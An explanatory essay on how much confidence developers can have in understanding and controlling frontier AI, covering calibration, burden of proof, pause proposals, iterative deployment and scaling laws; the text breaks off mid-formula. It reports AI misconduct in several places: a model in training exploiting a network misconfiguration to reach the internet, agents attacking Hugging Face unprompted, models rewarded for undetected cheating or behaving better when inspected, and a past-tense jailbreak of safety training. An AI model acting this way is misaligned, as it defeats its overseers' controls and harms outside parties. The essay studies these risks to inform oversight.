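# How much confidence to place in human understanding and control of advanced AI before it is built, and how evidence can establish it

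## What does it mean to be confident that an AI system is understood and controlled?

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide whether to train each new system, whether to let their own staff use it, and whether to release it to the public. Each decision depends on whether people understand the system well enough to predict what it will do, and whether they could restrain or stop it if it did something else. An engineer who builds a bridge can answer most such questions from the design, but the makers of the most capable AI systems mostly cannot, because nobody designs the behaviour of these systems line by line and because some of these decisions come before the system exists.

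The systems discussed here are frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. A program that plays chess better than any person is not a frontier model, because it can only play chess.

### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units and the connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers first collect a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they run this data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A language model typically has to predict the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is wrong. Next, in reinforcement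 learning, the model produces answers or works through tasks, the developers' software rewards good results and penalises bad ones, and the weights change again. The company's staff then start using the model, often with tools such as a web browser, and customers get it later if the company decides to release it. In practice these stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between them.

Programmers write the procedure that trains an AI system, but the system's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Developers want a product that gives accurate and helpful information, but they train it to predict the next word, which only partly matches that goal. What a model learns also does not always carry over to new situations. Researchers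 have bypassed the safety training of some models simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

### Understanding and control

Understanding an AI system means being able to predict what it will do in new conditions and explain why. The explanation matters because someone who has only watched a system behave well can predict that it will continue to, but cannot tell which changes in conditions would make it stop.

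In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) build on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding as a commitment to a connected body of information that rests on fact, responds to evidence and lets a person draw nontrivial inferences. From this they derive five abilities that a decision-maker should demonstrate for both the system and the argument that it is safe: to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. The decision-maker should also list what they do not grasp and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues are concerned that a good safety document, which used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system, may no longer be when they work in a hurry and an AI system drafts the text. They have devised tests for the five abilities but have not yet tried them on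 decision-makers.

Control is the ability to direct, correct, restrain or stop a system, even if it acts against its developers' wishes. This last condition separates control from alignment, which is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other, because a perfectly aligned system would need no restraint and a well-controlled system could do little harm even if it were poorly aligned.

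People can have some control over a system that they do not understand. On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used a configuration error in the service that looks up internet addresses to get past its network barriers, and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company has also built a "control room" that can cut off further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The switch is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project does not need its own. The person who gives the order does not need to know why the model acted as it did, but does need to notice in time, and the 35 seconds (OpenAI's own figure) start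 only with the order. The episode also shows that one part of control can fail while another works, since OpenAI was able to halt the training after the network barriers failed.

The opposite case, understanding without control, arises most easily with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Suppose outsiders studied such a model for a year and could then name exactly which inputs make it give dangerous instructions, and explain the mechanism. Nobody understands a model that well at present, but the lack of control is already real. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and Bengio and colleagues point out that users can remove the safeguards more easily than with a closed model and run the model where no one monitors it.

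### Confidence and risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Confidence is the probability that a stated claim about a system is true, given the evidence. The two are easy to confuse because the claim may itself be about a probability.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster to distinguish a claim from confidence in that claim. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the example, the forecaster announces that it will be sunny all day tomorrow. She has been wrong on 1 in 20 of the days for which she forecast sun, so if her record is a fair guide to the future, she can have 95% confidence in this forecast. The 95% measures the reliability of her forecasting method, so it would be the same if she forecast rain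 and her record with rain were equally good.

Suppose a developer claims that a system has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster within a year. This is also a forecast, so we can ask how often similar claims, reached in the same way, are correct. As an invented example, suppose the claim deserves 90% confidence, and in the other 10% of cases the reasoning contains a mistake and the true chance of disaster is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900. This is about eleven times the claimed maximum, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the developer's reasoning was mistaken.

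Developers can to some extent trade the strength of a safety claim against their confidence in it. According to Barrett and colleagues, an argument may justify only modest confidence that a system poses no cyber risk at all, but more confidence that the probability of damage above a stated sum is no more than some percentage. A listener therefore learns little from "we are 95% confident that the system is safe" until the developer specifies what "safe" means.

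### Calibration

A weather forecaster has a great advantage over anyone who assesses AI systems, because she finds out every evening whether she was right. Over the years she can measure her calibration, which is how closely her stated confidence matches how often her forecasts come true.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) deals with the confidence that AI systems attach to their own answers, but its definition serves equally well for people. Let c be the stated confidence in a claim, and let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Calibration then requires, for every level of confidence p that anyone states,

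Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

or in words: of all the claims made with 90% confidence, 90% are true. The usual measure of how far someone falls short is the expected calibration error. One sorts the claims into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins. An expert who makes 100 claims at 90%, of which 80 hold, and another 100 at 60%, of which 60 hold, has gaps of 10 points and zero, and so an error of 5 points.

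Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a town where the sun shines on 70% of days, a forecaster who says "70%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell which days will be sunny. An assessor of AI systems could be calibrated in the same way by giving every new system the average success rate of the old ones.

For frontier models, the main difficulty is the shortage of cases. Checking whether claims made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time takes hundreds of such claims with known outcomes, but there are few new frontier models, and each differs from the last in ways that may matter. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes a weaker property for use when data are scarce, called rank-calibration, which requires only that accuracy rise with stated confidence. This would be a less demanding standard for safety assessors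 too, though even a correct ranking would not establish whether the systems ranked safest are safe enough.

### Chance and ignorance

A well-calibrated expert can be unsure for different reasons. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process that generates the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A gambler who knows that a die is fair has only aleatoric uncertainty, and no amount of study will tell him the next throw. If he suspects that the die favours one face but does not know which, he also has epistemic uncertainty, and a few hundred throws would remove most of it.

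Uncertainty about AI systems comes from both chance and ignorance. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so it might give a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries by chance alone. But we are uncertain out of ignorance if we don't know whether that rate holds everywhere or rises to 1 in 10 in some type of conversation that no tester thought of. More tests of the familiar type will measure the familiar rate more precisely but won't resolve that question. One partial remedy is to train several models on the same problem and see where they disagree, since strong disagreement suggests that the data don't settle the answer. This helps less if all the models share the same blind spot.

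*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) criticises machine-learning papers for seldom addressing brittle assumptions or changed conditions. These papers routinely report confidence intervals, but the intervals cover only sampling error. It argues that because there is so little data on advanced AI, ignorance itself becomes a key variable. It recommends regular audits of how accurate researchers' forecasts have been, and a blunt statement of limits with every result, such as "This holds under A, B, C; beyond that, uncertainty balloons". Most of what a decision-maker wants to know about a system that no one has built yet falls outside the conditions under which existing results hold.

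### What evidence exists at each decision

Before training there is no system to examine, so all the evidence is about earlier and weaker models, the trends across them, the training plan with its data and rewards, and the barriers around the computers on which the training will run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The decision to continue can come up many times during a run, and once training has started there is a partly trained model to examine. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and concedes that the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

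By the time a company considers using a model internally, the model has been trained and the company can run evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. It can also search the training records for incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) emphasises sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what a model can reach, for the research stage, and alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use. According to IT之家's summary, this is because employees may connect the model to the wider internet, to the company's messages and code, and to its internal infrastructure. A claim that the model cannot get out is then of little use, and the company needs to be confident instead that the model will not misbehave with the access it has, or that staff will catch it if it does.

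A decision on release can draw on all of this and on weeks or months of internal use. It also has to account for outside users, who will misuse a model in ways that employees would not. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests before release do not reliably predict how systems perform in the world. Direct evidence of that performance comes only after release, which is too late to change the decision for an open-weight model.

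How the different kinds of evidence depend on each other becomes clearer from a pilot scheme that the company announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Four outside organisations will examine its models and safeguards from within. One of them, Apollo Research, will look into whether models could covertly work against their developers, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes the four claims that it will assess:

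- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong evaluations and deliberate attacks by testers do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about internal use has no evidence until staff have used the model for some time. Much of the rest depends on the claim about detectability, because a clean record is weak evidence if nobody could have detected an offence. thezvi welcomes the scheme but objects that the assessors will not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised, which limits what they can find.

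More evidence can increase confidence that a system has a dangerous capability. OpenAI first assessed that its model Astra might reach "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which a model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) stated that the model meets that level.

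### The two errors

A decision-maker can go wrong by trusting an unsafe system or by refusing a safe one. Perfect evidence would prevent both mistakes, but the evidence people actually have leaves many cases unclear. The burden of proof determines the outcome in those cases. It is the rule about who has to produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive.

Suppose 100 systems come up for decision, 90 of them safe and 10 unsafe, though nobody knows which. Assessors correctly clear 60 of the safe ones and reject 5 of the unsafe ones. They cannot tell whether each of the other 35 is safe.

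| Who has to prove the case | What happens to the 35 unclear systems | Safe systems refused | Unsafe systems trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer must show safety | All refused | 30 | 0 |
| The objector must show danger | All accepted | 0 | 5 |

The assessors are equally good in both rows. Moving the burden of proof replaces one kind of error with the other. Only better evidence reduces both, by shrinking the group of 35. The invented numbers assume that assessors never clear an unsafe system by mistake. Real assessors sometimes would, so even a strict burden of proof on the developer would let some unsafe systems through.

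Whether 5 avoided failures justify 30 refusals depends on how much harm each does. A refusal withholds real benefits in medicine, scientific research and other fields, but a company can usually reverse it when better evidence comes in, while some failures cannot be undone. The harm from refusals is easy to overlook, though, because if a system is never used, nobody learns that it was harmless. Governments face a similar choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." Governments that act early may impose measures that do not work or do harm, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

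A developer that cannot rule out a danger can also release the model with additional safeguards, instead of withholding it or simply trusting it. Several developers did this in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, though the tests had not shown that they would. If the burden of proof had been on those who objected, the companies could have released the models as they were. By adding safeguards, they accepted the burden of proof about the models' abilities, but they then had to show that the safeguards would work.

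## Should trust be withheld until evidence has earned it?

Assigning a burden of proof means deciding who must provide the proof, how strong it must be, and when it is due. A developer might have to show that a system is probably safe or almost certainly safe, and might have to do so before training begins or only before release. Some people would forbid the most powerful systems until someone has shown that they are safe. Others would proceed in steps that each depend on evidence, and still others would learn mainly by putting systems into use. A fourth group thinks confidence in the system is the wrong goal and would rather prepare society for failures.

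### No building until safety is shown

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's newly released GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The letter also set a general standard that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. This confidence must be well justified and increase with the size of a system's potential effects. Under this standard, a system that could run a national electricity grid would need far more justification than a spelling checker. The letter gave no figure for how much confidence is enough.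 It came closest in calling for shared safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal law.

The same institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Even a perfect demonstration of safety could meet only the first condition, because the second concerns who has the right to accept the risk. Some American politicians want a permanent ban, which no amount of evidence would lift. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would impose one on superintelligence, according to the news site Common Dreams, and pause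 other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for a similar policy on different grounds in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training rewards a system for its behaviour, but many different internal goals would produce the same behaviour during training, and nobody knows how to choose among them. They conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly end up with goals its makers did not intend, that most such goals leave no place for human beings, and that humanity would not get a second try. Yudkowsky and Soares think we already know enough to expect disaster, whereas signatories of the 2023 letter hold that nobody knows enough to proceed, so a reader who finds the book overconfident can still accept the letter.

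All these proposals face a serious difficulty, because the evidence they demand may not exist until someone builds the systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that the gravest problems might arise only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) what developers would have done with a pause in 2023. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The letter had already proposed that developers and independent experts use the pause to write and audit common safety protocols. And by Amodei's own account, his objection no longer applies to current models, which he calls "an almost endless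 gold mine of insight." He believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment.

### Whether anything short of proof is enough

If developers must first show that their AI is safe, that could mean they must prove it. In *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion on a forum for AI safety researchers, one participant split this idea into two claims. The normative claim is that building powerful AI without proof-level guarantees would be irresponsible, given how bad extinction is. The empirical claim is that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without something like a proof. The participant was unsure about the normative claim and rejected the empirical one.

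The case for the empirical claim starts from the premise that powerful AI will change the world, so its effects will be either very good or very bad. The second premise is that human values are fragile, so a goal that leaves out one important thing people care about can lead to a terrible outcome. The conclusion is that there are far more ways to go wrong than right, and only a proof could exclude all the wrong ones. The participant found this convincing if people had to write a goal as a mathematical function and give it to a machine that pursued it perfectly, but thought that developers had many other options.

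Confidence can also be justified without proof. A traveller can work out how to catch a flight without missing several first, and without proof that the plan will work. No theorem guarantees that the aeroplane will stay up either, but passengers rightly trust it because the physics is well understood, the parts have been tested and aeroplanes have completed an enormous number of flights. The comparison is less helpful for a new kind of AI system, which has no such theory or record and, unlike an aeroplane, may behave better when it is being inspected.

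Participants raised a version of this last difficulty from computer security, where it seems partly true that only proof protects against an adversary who searches for every weakness. One participant answered that developers might establish by other means that the system will not become an adversary. The participant argued that a system that learns to work against people must at some point learn that doing so benefits it, and that developers could notice this. When pressed, the participant conceded that this argument could not support more than 99% confidence. But the participant also thought it overwhelmingly likely that somebody would deploy such a system with less confidence than anyone would want, whatever safety researchers did.

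Proving that a system will be beneficial requires first expressing "beneficial" in mathematics, and the only way to check that translation is for many competent people to look for mistakes and find none. Researchers who work on guaranteed safety hope to combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification. The certificate holds only relative to the model of the world, so a mistake in the model could make it worthless. The approach would still help, because reviewers would have less to check than the whole AI system. However, a design simple enough to permit a proof may be less capable than its competitors.

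By the end, the participants mostly agreed that there are options besides proof and trial and error. They still disagreed about whether dangerous failures will first appear in a form that people survive. One expected smaller failures with the same underlying cause to come first, so that developers could notice, understand and fix them. Another saw no reason why every failure of a very capable system should show up earlier in a weaker one. A system might pursue a reasonable substitute for what people want, look well aligned while it is weak, and find ways to exploit the difference once it is strong. The first participant also thought that developers would fix the underlying cause, but guessed that other people would expect only a superficial patch.

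### Going ahead in steps

Anthropic published its *Core views* two weeks before the open letter. *Core views* says that nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In its optimistic scenario, existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient, and the chance of catastrophe from safety failures is very small. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, controlling a system broadly more capable than humans is essentially impossible, so nobody should build one. Anthropic planned research that would be useful in all three, and intended to commit to developing models beyond certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards. If the evidence pointed to the pessimistic scenario, the company saw its job as warning of the danger.

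Anthropic also wrote that people should always act as if they may be in a pessimistic or nearly pessimistic scenario unless they have sufficient evidence that they are not. This burden of proof is strict, and it is hard to meet because, according to the company, the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how little reassurance good behaviour may give. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that we are in the pessimistic scenario, and a model passes a test that it would pass with 95% probability in the optimistic scenario and 90% in the pessimistic one. For simplicity, ignore the intermediate scenario. The chance that we are in the pessimistic scenario is then

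(0.2 × 0.90) / (0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.19

so the successful test has lowered it by about one percentage point. To learn more, developers need tests that a model would probably fail in the pessimistic scenario, and it is not obvious that such tests exist for today's models.

By late 2026 the company's emphasis had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, it would stop. He does want to slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports one measure that bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from research on its successors for 14 days, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei wants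 a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days. People would use the time to study the model before it helps to build the next one.

These statements are compatible with the ones from 2023, but the default seems to have moved. In 2023 Anthropic would assume that the worst case was possible until evidence excluded it, whereas now it will continue until evidence persuades it to stop. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or why he would find out in time if it were not. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, raised a related doubt about *Core views*, which did not explain why the company would resist the strong incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and employees would all have. Its conduct since then is mixed evidence. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although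 no incident had forced it to. But Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, says that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raise an objection that would apply even if motives were better. They argue that approving models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. Companies, they say, would continue as before "with a stamp of approval". Proceeding in steps requires tests that can detect when the next step is unsafe, and without such tests the policy amounts to proceeding unchecked.

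### Learning from use

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing increasingly capable systems one after another and using what people learn from each to make the next one safer. It has given two main reasons. *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that theory and laboratory research cannot reveal every problem. *Our approach to AI safety* argues that society needs time to adjust, and that people can take a more informed part in decisions about AI once they have used it.

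OpenAI used to be more cautious about moving from one system to the next. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. By 2025 it regarded this as the right approach for a world in which AI advances in sudden jumps, where people have to treat present systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to call for. But it had come to see progress as continuous, and therefore believed that experience with the current system is the way to make the next one safe. The same disagreement had divided the forum in 2019, and OpenAI was now on the hopeful side.

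Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company was rewriting its history. He had worked on the release of GPT-2 and considered its caution fully consistent with iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the new account tilted OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His criticism exposes a gap in iterative deployment, which lets a company learn from each release but doesn't settle what to do when the evidence about the next model is unclear.

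The doctrine's best recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Employees using a model that could work on a task for a long time saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from these failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. No theorist had to foresee the problem, but the method worked because the failures happened inside a company that could withdraw the model and employees noticed them.

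That same month, during an evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. Release policy alone could not have prevented this, because the harm reached an outside company before OpenAI had released anything. OpenAI has since tightened its controls on the stages before release. In November 2026 it described a safety review required before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release, and said that it trains frontier models without live internet access.

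OpenAI has also withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Under the rule that Brundage feared, OpenAI would have needed incontrovertible evidence of danger to hold the model back. Here, falling short of a standard was enough, which is close to what Anthropic proposed in 2023.

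### Preparing society for failure

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to turn a new method into useful products and longer to reorganise their work around them. If they are right, people will have time to respond to problems as they appear.

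Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can make a model safe in isolation. A persuasive email can be used to sell shoes or steal passwords, and the model that writes it lacks the context to distinguish the two. An email filter or a bank's fraud department has more of that context, so that is where much of the defence belongs. They therefore favour resilience, the ability of society to limit harm and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands. A stronger email filter is useful whether the threat comes from a frontier model, an old model or a human criminal, and people can build one without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

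A 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal supports this view by criticizing p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. The writers claim no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental collapse, and they recommend examining how each predicted disaster would happen. Their example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but found it plausible that an AI system could secretly manufacture enough greenhouse gas to cause extinction. The writers ask why a system that can secretly take over factories on that scale could not also build more warheads. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe even if humanity survived, so extinction seems a poor standard for AI safety.

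The essay is weaker on misalignment. It calls the concept incoherent because people apply it both when a model follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when a model breaks the rules to solve a problem. But in the bioweapon case the model does what its user wants and its developer forbids, and we can describe that conflict between their intentions without contradiction. The essay also points out that every prominent incident involved models in tests designed to push their limits, often with the usual safeguards switched off, and compares these tests to flights of a prototype aircraft. But one of these incidents was an attack on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in a test. The essay explains the attack by saying that training had rewarded undetected cheating, which is a reason to expect similar behaviour wherever training rewards the same thing.

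Resilience also requires that defenders have time to respond and that their means of responding survive the attack. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his judgement, and no one has measured the risk. Engineers who improve a filter after each attack could do little if an attack disabled their computers. Defenders also need evidence about models to know which abilities to prepare for.

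### What waiting can and cannot undo

The most common argument for withholding trust is that we can reverse a mistaken refusal but not a catastrophe. One participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* concluded from this that a fairly rough argument that a system is dangerous should be enough reason to leave it switched off, but an argument for switching it on would have to be strong.

We can write this as a comparison. Let B be the benefit that people lose by waiting a year, L the loss if there is a catastrophe, and r the amount by which the year's wait reduces the probability of catastrophe. Waiting is worthwhile if

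r × L > B

Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a year's delay. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points, which seems easy to achieve. Irreversibility is a reason to treat the loss from a catastrophe as very large, but we would still need to estimate how much harm the delay would do and how much it would reduce the risk.

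B is not zero, and some of it is also irreversible, because people die during an unnecessary delay even if humanity can recover from it. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The value of r depends on what people do with the year. If nobody learns anything or improves any safeguard, r is zero and the delay is pure loss, however terrible a catastrophe would be. This is why Amodei's question about the extra time matters. But if L is a million times B, another year's wait is justified whenever it reduces the risk by more than one in a million, and there would almost always be enough left to learn to justify one more. Anyone who relies on irreversibility therefore needs a rule for when to stop waiting. The 2025 Statement's condition of scientific consensus is one such rule, although a few dissenters could argue for decades about whether the consensus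 was broad enough.

Rivals can make r negative. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that if the United States paused and China did not, the danger might come from Chinese models instead, and those models would eventually overtake the American ones. Amodei reckons, according to Freedom Bunker, that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not pause alone for long without losing its lead.

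Standing down can still be better than racing. Participants in the 2019 thread imagined two teams that would each rather win than see the other win, but would prefer either outcome to a catastrophe. Both have cut so many corners that the first team's system would cause a catastrophe with 99% probability and the second's with 98%. If the first team credibly stands down, its rival no longer has to hurry and might reduce its risk to about 1%. Suppose the first team values a catastrophe at 0, its own success at 1 and its rival's success at b. Racing and finishing first is worth 0.01 to it, while standing down would then be worth about 0.99 × b, so it should stand down unless it considers its rival's success almost as bad as a catastrophe.

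The answer can change when the risks are less extreme. If our system has a 10% risk and an unhurried rival's would have 5%, standing down is better only if 0.95 × b is more than 0.90, which means b must be above about 0.95. The calculation also assumes that the rival would really slow down. Each team would prefer the other to give way, as in a game of chicken.

Governments have shown little willingness to yield. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered Amodei's first essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would help each side learn of the other's accidents, but it would not commit either to wait.

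### Values and facts

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same evidence. People differ over how to weigh a small risk to all future generations against cures for people who are ill now, and over how bad it would be if a rival state built superintelligence safely. Experiments also cannot establish whether the public must consent before a company takes a risk on everyone's behalf.

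Arguments about a pause often mix such questions with factual ones. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. An opponent of a pause who answers yes objects only because others might not take part, so better ways to verify an agreement could change their mind. An opponent who answers no thinks either that the benefits are worth the risk or that developers can make the risk small enough.

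The four camps disagree mostly about facts, including how far developers can reduce the risk. Researchers can record whether an extra year of work on existing models produces methods that also succeed on the next ones. Economists can measure how fast organisations adopt AI, which bears on whether society would have the time that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Companies can publish the failures that their tests missed and that later appeared in use. It is harder to find out whether a survivable warning will come before the worst failures. Each warning that developers understand and fix is some evidence that one will, but if one of the worst failures came without warning, people would learn this too late to prevent it.

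## Can the behaviour of an unbuilt system be predicted from those that exist?

Confidence in a system that does not exist yet is a forecast from earlier models. The hope that a survivable failure will serve as a warning before the worst ones also depends on forecasting, because the warning helps only if the next system resembles the one that failed. After several years of practice, developers are good at predicting how accurately a model will guess the next word. They are much worse at predicting which abilities will come with that accuracy, and some changes in behaviour have surprised even the people who caused them.

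### Predicting the average error

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Developers look at the probability p that it gave to the token that really came next, and score the prediction as −ln p. A perfect prediction scores 0, a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and a probability of 25% scores 1.39. The average of these scores over n tokens of text that the model did not see in training is its loss, also called log-perplexity:

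L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the resources that go into training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. Both shrink as the model and its training data grow, but each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before.

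*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With these values, the formula gives Gopher an avoidable loss (everything except E) of about 0.30, of which 0.25 comes from limited training data. A model with only 70 billion weights but 1.4 trillion training tokens would need roughly the same amount of computation, and its avoidable loss should be about 0.25. Hoffmann and colleagues built that model, Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

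OpenAI went further with GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast the model's final loss by fitting a simpler law, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the amount of computation, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to it. Few sciences can extrapolate accurately by a factor of 10,000. However, outsiders learned of the forecast only together with the result, so they have to trust that OpenAI did not leave out other forecasts that failed.

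The method works under conditions that are easy to overlook. OpenAI, for example, trained the small models in the same way as the large one. When researchers get such details wrong, a law can fit their experiments and still give bad predictions. According to a law from 2020, developers with ten times more computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a little over three times, and traced part of the error to the earlier team's use of one fixed training schedule for all its models. In the meantime, several companies had built models that were too large for their training data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the predictions of Chinchilla's own formula got worse as the gap in computation between the small models and the large one widened.

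### Why a loss does not say which abilities appear

A language model's loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any ability that worries people. Suppose one token in 1,000 is a hard step in a proof or a program, and the loss on these tokens falls from 5 in one model to 0.1 in the next. The probability given to the right step rises from below 1% to about 90%, but this lowers the overall loss by only about 0.005. Slightly better guesses about comma placement could lower it by the same amount, so someone who knows only the average can't tell which happened.

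Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, will complete a 100-step task in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. A tester who records only completed tasks sees almost no successes and then a sudden jump, even though accuracy per step improved gradually.

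If that were the whole difficulty, developers could measure small chances of success in small models and extrapolate them. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It found that, averaged over the problems, the negative logarithm of the pass rate falls as a power of computation:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

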